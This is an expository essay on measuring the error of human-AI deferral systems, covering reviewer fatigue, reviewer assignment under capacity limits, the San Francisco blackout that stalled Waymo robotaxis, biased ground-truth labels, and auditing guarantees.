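Deferring a medium case prevents only 0.02 errors on average. With 200 cases already deferred, adding another cancels this benefit if it raises reviewers' error rate on the others by 0.01 percentage points.

Evidence from radiology gives some reason to take a rise of half seriously. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne et al., 2026) cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which the rate of correct recalls fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 continuous readings, so the share of cases that readers failed to recall rose from 22 to 34 percent, or by just over half. The study was about time of day, so tiredness from reading may not explain all of the increase.

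Zhang and colleagues account for fatigue by giving the deferral rule each image along with the number of cases the reviewer has already handled that session. They train the rule by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the team as accurate as possible while keeping the human's share of cases within set limits. Since every deferral affects the reviewer's accuracy on later ones, the rule has to learn when not to defer a case so that the reviewer is less tired for later cases.

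The experiments use simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. This pattern comes from psychological research on skill and mental workload, and Zhang and colleagues drew the exact values at random from ranges they chose. On one set of images, for example, reviewers started between 70 and 90 percent accurate and could end between 40 and 50 percent.

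They summarised each method by its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. On that image set, the advantage over the best competing method depended on how quickly the reviewers tired:

| Simulated reviewer | Fatigue-aware rule | Best other method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

They also ran the method on images of colon tissue, using the 1997 mammography curve instead of an invented one. The method again beat the alternatives, but the errors were still simulated.

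The simulation does not account for images that are hard for both the AI and the reviewer. At any given moment, the simulated reviewer is equally likely to misread any image, easy or hard. Every image is also equally tiring, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation. Real reviewers of deferred cases would probably do worse than the simulated one, because those cases are harder to read and may tire them faster.

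Companies that run driverless vehicles try to limit fatigue among remote staff with rules about work and rest. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, puts its remote staff on 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks away from the desk, trains them to manage fatigue and lets them take time off when tired. May Mobility asks its agents before every shift whether they are well rested. These measures may well help, but a tired agent still gets the next request if the system assigns requests regardless of workload.

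### Saving the best reviewer

With several reviewers, an obvious rule is to send each case to the most accurate person who is free. Suppose a senior reviewer has time for only one of these two cases, and the first arrives slightly earlier:

| | Senior reviewer's error | Junior reviewer's error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First case | 5% | 6% |
| Second case | 10% | 40% |

The obvious rule assigns the first case to the senior reviewer and the second to the junior one, for an expected 0.45 errors. The opposite assignment reduces that to 0.16. The senior reviewer is better at both cases, but by 1 percentage point on the first and 30 on the second.

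Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy under such limits gives each reviewer (or model) a fixed penalty and assigns each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy minus that penalty. With a 10-point penalty for the senior reviewer, the first case goes to the junior reviewer, who scores 94 to the senior's 85, and the second goes to the senior, who scores 80 to the junior's 60. Any penalty between 1 and 30 points gives the same result.

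The operator won't know in advance how large an advantage to require before sending a case to the senior reviewer. Wu and colleagues estimate this threshold with a running counter that goes up when a reviewer gets more than their planned share of cases and down when they get less. The busier the senior reviewer has been, the larger the advantage a new case needs.

In their set-up, capacities are targets to meet, which can affect team risk. Suppose a hospital decides that people will handle exactly 10 percent of scans, but people are more accurate than the model on only 6 percent. Meeting the target means deferring another 4 percent on which people are no more accurate than the model, and may be less accurate. An operator who treats capacity as a ceiling can defer only the 6 percent where people do better.

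When cases arrive in batches, the system can plan all the assignments together. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) does this for fraud alerts. One model estimates the chance that an alert is fraud, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns the whole batch to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine analysts, the method lowered the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average.

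Alves and colleagues used synthetic analysts whose errors depended on the features of each alert, which is more realistic than random errors. Real analysts may still be harder to predict, in which case planning would save less.

The method needs only one analyst's answer for each past alert, and the operator can change the limits every day as people go on leave. Alves and colleagues also argue against training the model and deferral rule together when staffing varies. A model trained this way can specialise in the cases it keeps, they say, and will then do badly on the others if analysts are absent and it has to decide them.

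### The San Francisco blackout

The queue formula assumes cases arrive independently, so that busy minutes and quiet minutes roughly even out. But a single event can make many systems uncertain at once. If the reviewer who handles 60 cases an hour receives 120 in one hour instead of the usual 48, about 60 are left over. Once arrivals return to 48 an hour, the reviewer can reduce the backlog by only 12 cases an hour, so clearing it takes about five hours.

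On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

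For the first few hours, the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer, so some cars stayed where they were at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Over the whole period, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. The count may include cars held up by ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark lights. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing shows that this is the number of stops.

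More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. According to SFCTA, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a March 2026 hearing that the city called the line 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

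The harm in these accounts came from waiting, which an error rate doesn't measure. Nothing in them suggests that the agents gave wrong answers. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

The blackout also shows that waiting cars cause more disruption when there are many of them. A three-minute pause at a junction goes from a nuisance to a possible blockage of the streets when dozens of cars do it, so stopping may be a poor default for a fleet even if it is safe for a single car. Aurora says its trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no one answered a request. Pulling off avoids blocking a lane as long as there is somewhere to pull over.

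### Asking less often

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published within days of the outage, explains that the company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Their earlier success is plausible, because the number of requests in a blackout grows with both the size of the fleet and the number of dark traffic signals. On the day of this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

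Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out. At the March hearing, Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who co-led the hearing, also wanted Waymo to expand its staff and be able to call on many more people in an emergency.

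In the terms of the queue model, Waymo has raised the threshold for deferring when reviewers' time is scarce. The cars also receive information that the whole district has lost power. With that information, a car can classify a single light with more confidence, so its own error rate should fall.

Whether this also lowers the risk of a crash depends on how often the agents used to stop a car from making a mistake. Dropping the checks adds little risk if the agents confirmed nearly every request, but if they regularly told cars to wait, some of the errors they prevented will now happen on the road. Waymo says in its filing that its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of situations, but doesn't give the share of requests in which the agent's answer changed what the car did.

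### What the companies told the Senate inquiry

In a 2026 inquiry, Senator Markey's office asked each company how many remote sessions it had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them changed the vehicle's plan. Seven companies withheld their rates. Of these, Aurora replied that the frequency varies, and May Mobility said that its rate keeps changing and that such numbers could mislead because companies measure them differently.

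May Mobility's concern about comparability is reasonable, since Waymo's requests include many that the car resolves before anyone answers. A standard definition of a request would address this better than not disclosing the figures.

Some companies reported delays, but mostly for the network connection. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey lists average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with 150 for Waymo's agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. These delays matter when an agent is looking at a moving scene. They don't include the time a request spends waiting for a free agent. During the blackout, that wait was long enough to leave cars stopped at intersections. Markey's office says he has since called on the federal road safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation.

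Staff numbers alone don't show how close a service is to its limit. If all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles were on the road and each request took an agent 30 seconds (an invented figure), the 70 or so agents on duty could answer about 8,400 requests an hour, or about 2.8 per vehicle. They would be busy 36 percent of the time at one request per vehicle per hour, but 96 percent of the time at 2.7, when even a small blackout would leave cars waiting.

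## Measuring team risk in a running system

To report how often its reviewers are wrong, an operator needs the right answers to the cases they decided, and the system's log may not contain them. A log of the Austin incident might hold only the car's question about the school bus and the agent's answer, "No". If the operator's software records that answer as the correct label, the log will appear to show that the car was unsure and the agent answered correctly.

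### When the reviewer's answer becomes the truth

The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever an operator scores its system against labels from its own reviewers. The reviewers' answers always match the labels, so their recorded error rate on deferred cases, $h_D$, is zero. The recorded team risk, $c\,r(c) + d\,h_D$, then reduces to $c\,r(c)$, which is the perfect-reviewer curve.

Every disagreement with a reviewer also counts as a model error in the log, which distorts $m_D$. Suppose the 1,000-case example has yes-or-no answers, model and reviewer errors are independent within each group, and the system defers the medium and hard groups. On average, the model and the reviewers disagree on 78.8 of the 300 deferred cases. Reviewers correct the model in 46.4 of those and replace a right answer with a wrong one in 32.4.

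| | Actual | According to the log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model error on deferred cases, $m_D$ | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Human error on deferred cases, $h_D$ | 15.3% | 0% |
| Team risk | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Gain over the model alone | 1.4 points | 7.9 points |

Medical researchers call a version of this problem incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test looks more accurate than it is when it forms part of the reference standard, the evidence that researchers treat as the truth. For example, one study of scans for faulty brain shunts used the decision to operate as its reference standard, but clinicians often rely on the scan result to make that decision. A log that treats the reviewer's answer as the truth has the same problem in full, because it compares the reviewer's answer with itself.

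Partial overlap between the human answers and the labels can also bias the measured human error rate. In the galaxy images that Palomba and colleagues used, the correct label was the majority vote of 30 annotators, and the "human" answer was one of those votes. A single vote seldom decides such a majority, so the bias is probably small. It can be larger with fewer annotators. If three annotators each err independently on 30 percent of yes-or-no questions, each will disagree with the majority on only 21 percent.

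### Where the truth can come from

The truth sometimes emerges later, when a tumour grows or a borrower defaults, but often it does so only after one of the possible decisions. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) points out that a university learns the grades of the students it admits but not of those it rejects. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a child maltreatment hotline where the outcome is known only if staff follow up a call. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) call this the selective labels problem in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*.

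Suppose reviewers receive 200 deferred scans, of which 40 show cancer. They flag 30 of the cancers and 20 of the healthy scans, so they make 30 errors (10 missed cancers and 20 false alarms), or 15 percent. Every flagged patient has a biopsy, but only one in ten of the others has a follow-up that would reveal a cancer. The clinic learns the truth about 50 flagged patients and 15 cleared ones, one of whom has cancer. On those 65 scans, the reviewers make 21 errors, or 32 percent. They also appear to miss 1 cancer in 31, when they actually miss 1 in 4. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes this pattern as partial verification bias, which makes a test look better at finding disease and worse at clearing healthy people.

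If the clinic chose the follow-ups at random, it can correct the estimate by counting each one ten times, which gives 30 errors in 200 again. This is the usual correction, which weights each checked case by one divided by its probability of being checked. It doesn't work if the clinic never follows up patients the reviewers cleared, because those patients then have zero probability of being checked.

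Outcomes can mislead even when they are recorded for every case. A patient who recovers after treatment may look like one who never needed it. The recorded outcome may also be a poor substitute for the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) cites research in which a badly chosen outcome introduced racial disparities in access to health resources.

Expert adjudicators can judge any case, but they may make the same mistakes as the reviewers. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference standard strongly biased the difference in accuracy between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not. Deferral plausibly comes close to this, since adjudicators and reviewers are both people and often have the same training. Suppose that on 100 hard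 yes-or-no cases the model makes 40 errors, the reviewers make 30, and the adjudicators make 15, all on cases the reviewers also got wrong. Measured against the adjudicators' answers, the reviewers make only 15 errors. If the model was right on 5 of the cases the adjudicators got wrong and wrong on the other 10, its measured errors fall only to 35. The reviewers then seem 20 points more accurate than the model, when the real difference is 10 points.

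Giving adjudicators evidence that the reviewers lacked reduces this problem. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for inflammation around tooth roots, warns that experts who label the same X-ray the model analyzed establish what the image shows, but not necessarily whether the patient has the disease. A separate three-dimensional scan is independent of that X-ray, but it detects only 89 to 91 percent of the disease found in tissue samples.

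A panel may have no clear answer on contested cases. In a simulation study in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues argue that forcing panels into yes-or-no verdicts can bias estimates of accuracy. An operator could instead score reviewers against the panel's probability. If the panel puts the chance of "yes" at 60 percent, a reviewer's "yes" counts as 0.4 of an error and a "no" as 0.6.

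Operators can also plant cases with known answers in the queue. These are easy to score and are a good check on whether reviewers are paying attention. But a case usually has a known answer because someone could settle it, so planted cases are likely to be easier than the ones the model defers. Reviewers' error rate on planted cases will therefore tend to understate $h_D$, especially when the real queue contains cases on which experts disagree.

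### A procedure for a live queue

An operator can estimate both parties' error rates without changing who decides any case:

1. Store the model's answer and confidence for every case, including those it defers, and don't show them to the reviewer.
2. Draw a random sample of deferred cases and have adjudicators judge them without seeing either answer.
3. Send reviewers a small random sample of the cases the model keeps, mainly those just above the threshold, mixed in with the ordinary queue. The model's answer still counts as the system's.
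4. Have adjudicators judge this sample too, and count each party's errors within each band of model confidence.

Adjudicators shouldn't see the earlier answers, because people who know a test was positive may search harder for signs of disease, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes. The reviewers' answers should come from the live queue, not a separate trial. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) argues that a deferral policy can alter human accuracy by filling the queue with cases of one class.

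Here are invented results for a system that defers every case below a confidence of 0.85, with 100 judged cases in each band:

| Model confidence | Share of all cases | Model errors | Reviewer errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.60 (deferred) | 5% | 44 | 31 |
| 0.60 to 0.75 (deferred) | 10% | 28 | 20 |
| 0.75 to 0.85 (deferred) | 15% | 12 | 15 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 (kept) | 30% | 6 | 9 |

The operator judged the same number of cases in each band, so each band needs to be weighted by its share of the traffic. A plain average over the deferred bands makes reviewers look 6 points more accurate than the model, but the weighted difference is 3.3 points ($m_D$ = 22.7 percent and $h_D$ = 19.3 percent). The gain from deferral is 0.3 × 3.3, or 1.0 point. If the figures are right, letting the model keep the 0.75 to 0.85 band would raise the gain to about 1.5 points with half as many reviews.

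### How many cases to judge

The figures may be inaccurate because 100 cases per band is a small sample. If reviewers make 30 errors in 100 cases, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points, and a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 21 to 39 percent. Halving the interval's width takes 400 cases. The 3-point difference between 12 and 15 errors in the table could easily be due to chance.

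Having both parties answer the same cases can make the comparison more precise. Suppose the model makes 40 errors in 100 cases and the reviewers make 30. If each party answered a separate sample of 100 cases, the 10-point difference has a margin of about ±13 points. If both answered the same 100 cases and were both wrong on 24 of them, the margin falls to about ±9 points, because the difference depends only on the 22 cases that exactly one party got wrong. The margin shrinks because the same cases tend to be hard for both parties. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 12 cases, and the margin would still be about ±13 points.

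Using the same cases also saves adjudicators' time, because cases on which the model and the reviewer agree cancel out of $m_D - h_D$. In the 1,000-case example, this difference is 4.7 points, and an operator needs about 460 deferred cases to bring the margin of error down to that size. The model and the reviewers would disagree on only about 120 of those, and the adjudicators can skip the rest. But to estimate $h_D$ itself, they also have to judge a sample of the agreements, since the model and the reviewer are sometimes both wrong.

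The cases the AI keeps also need checking, because nobody otherwise reviews them in a running system. If a random sample of 300 kept cases contains 3 errors, the estimated selective risk (the error rate on kept cases) is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

### Estimating the effect at the threshold

Some operators have only old logs, with one answer per case. Palomba and colleagues offer a way to use these logs, adapted from research on the effects of medicines and policies. Deferral is the treatment, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the model answers and one if the human does, and the effect of deferring the case is the difference between them.

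If the log contains the model's answers on deferred cases, an operator who knows the right answers can calculate how deferral changed accuracy on each deferred case and average the effect over any group. In chest X-rays at 80 percent coverage, deferral improved accuracy on male patients' deferred scans by about 26 points. For female patients, the estimated improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped men but not women, though the estimates for women may have been too noisy to show a benefit.

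The model's answers on deferred cases may be missing, for example because the owner won't disclose them to an outside auditor. Human answers can be missing instead, as when a hospital passes some of its doctors' cases to a model and no doctor reads them. For both situations, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of the deferral threshold. If the threshold is a confidence of 0.85, a case at 0.849 goes to a reviewer and one at 0.851 stays with the model, but the two should be about equally hard. A jump in accuracy at the threshold therefore estimates the difference in accuracy between the reviewer and the model on such cases.

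This works if the score alone determines who answers and the log preserves at least the order of the scores. The model's and the humans' expected accuracy must also change smoothly across the threshold. It might not if people know the rule and can influence the score, as when spammers learn to word posts so that the model is just confident enough to decide on them itself. Palomba and colleagues suggest checking whether an unusual number of cases sit just to one side of the threshold, whether traits such as patients' age jump there, and whether accuracy also jumps at thresholds the system never used. These checks can expose a violation but can't rule one out.

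The estimate covers only cases at the threshold. For the system in the table of confidence bands, the estimate would probably be that reviewers are about 3 points worse than the model, even though deferral as a whole removes errors. It excludes the cases below 0.60, where reviewers help most. If the operator used different thresholds in different periods, with the same model and similar reviewers, the method can also cover the cases between those thresholds.

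The framework also assumes that the result on one case doesn't depend on which other cases the system defers. This isn't true when a longer queue makes reviewers less accurate, so an estimate from a quiet month may understate the risk in a busy one.

If an operator can collect new data, sending some cases to both the AI and the human (double reading) is better than relying on the deferral threshold, because it doesn't require accuracy to change smoothly. Palomba and colleagues reject a related method because it would have to defer cases at random. Double reading avoids that objection because whoever would normally decide each case still does.

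### What guarantees about auditing cover

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms, backed by a mathematical guarantee, that select which AI answers an auditor should check as cases arrive. The operator chooses $\alpha$, the largest acceptable share of AI errors that escape an audit.

In the simplest version, the auditor checks every answer whose confidence is below a moving threshold, plus a small random share of those above it. If a random check finds an error, the threshold rises and the auditor sees more cases. Each error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. Suppose $\alpha$, the target share of errors that escape the auditor, is 10 percent, and the auditor randomly checks 5 percent of the answers above the threshold. An error found above the threshold then moves it 170 times as far as one found below,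 partly because each error found above represents about 20 errors there. If errors keep occurring at a steady rate, the share that escapes settles at $\alpha$, however poor the confidence scores are.

The proof assumes that the auditor is always right, and Gibbs and colleagues list fallible auditors as a question for future work. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate over all cases. If at most a share $\alpha$ of its errors escape, then

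$$\text{team risk} \le \alpha\,e + d\,h_D$$

The guarantee covers only the first term, the model's errors on the cases it keeps. In the 1,000-case example, 7 of the model's 67 errors are on kept cases, so an operator could truthfully say that people review nearly 90 percent of the model's errors. Those 7 errors make the first term 0.7 percent, but the reviewers' own errors add 4.6 percentage points and bring team risk to 5.3 percent.

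Gibbs and colleagues also offer a version that limits the "total error rate", which they define as the number of unaudited errors divided by the number of decisions. This is again $c\,r(c)$, the perfect-reviewer figure, so it leaves out any errors the reviewers make.

A fallible auditor weakens the first term too, because the algorithm adjusts the threshold using only the errors the auditor finds. Suppose the auditor finds 90 percent of the errors below the threshold but only 45 percent of those above it, where wrong answers may look more convincing. The algorithm would hold the escape rate near 10 percent of the errors the auditor finds, but about 18 percent of all errors would escape.

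The experiments can't show how large these effects are. In the data-labelling tests, an AI answer counts as wrong if it differs from the human label, and an audit replaces the answer with that label, so an audited case can't count as wrong. This is a reasonable test of whether the algorithm keeps the escape rate near its target, which it mostly did.

### Agents that ask a mentor

Similar guarantees exist for AI agents that can ask a person what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that takes a long series of actions, any of which could cause irreparable harm. At each step it can act or ask a mentor, who demonstrates an action. They define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of getting through the whole series without a catastrophe minus the agent's chance. In their main theorem, they prove that expected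 regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero as the series gets longer.

The theorem assumes that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, and that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn, but not that the mentor is good. A mentor with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe at each step has about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely, and so does an agent with zero regret. For a 99 percent chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely, the mentor's risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

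Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's meaning depends on the mentor. They recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and say that if no such person exists, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, again measured against a mentor who may be suboptimal.

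### How much the reviewers' success rate matters

A simulation of food benefits shows how a forecast changes with this unmeasured quantity. SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food, sometimes pays too much or too little. Under a 2025 law, states where these errors reach 6 percent of benefits will have to pay part of the cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a system in which an AI flags possible mistakes in a case file and an experienced reviewer checks them before the state pays.

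The main simulation assumes that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors it flags. Both rates are assumptions, not measurements. Chohlas-Wood then varied the reviewers' rate and counted how many of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6 percent would get below it:

| Assumed reviewer success on flagged errors | AI flags alone | AI flags plus risk scores and ordinary reviews |
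| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

The AI and its flags are the same in every row. For the combined approach, reducing the AI's detection rate to 60 percent leaves 25 jurisdictions below the limit. Reducing reviewers' success to 60 percent does slightly more damage. If the AI misses an error and the case has no other flags, an ordinary review may still find it, but a flagged case gets no further review, so an error missed in the flag check remains.

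The simulation assumes that ordinary reviews, in which staff search part of a file without a flag to guide them, have a success rate of only 50 percent. Raising that rate to 80 percent brings all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, with or without AI flags. The simulation also assumes that reviewers who check a false flag never turn a correct payment into a wrong one.

A state that adopted such a system could replace these assumptions with data. State auditors already re-examine a random sample of SNAP cases each month, interview the households again and collect new information. Comparing the auditors' findings with the reviewers' decisions on the same cases would give the reviewers' actual success rate.

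### What a deployer should report

For the 1,000-case example with the medium and hard groups deferred, a useful report would contain these figures:

| Figure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Coverage | 70% |
| Model error on kept cases, from a random check | 1.0% |
| Model error on deferred cases, $m_D$ | 20.0% |
| Human error on the same cases, $h_D$ | 15.3% |
| Team risk | 5.3% |
| Error if the model decided everything | 6.7% |
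| Error if people decided everything | 6.0% |

Each error rate needs an uncertainty interval, the number of cases behind it and a description of how the operator established the right answers. The operator should break down $m_D$ and $h_D$ by confidence band, and by patient group or language where the sample is large enough. The report should also include waiting times and the number of unanswered cases, which error rates leave out. If there is room for only two numbers, they should be team risk and the error rate of the model alone, because the difference between them measures the reviewers' contribution.
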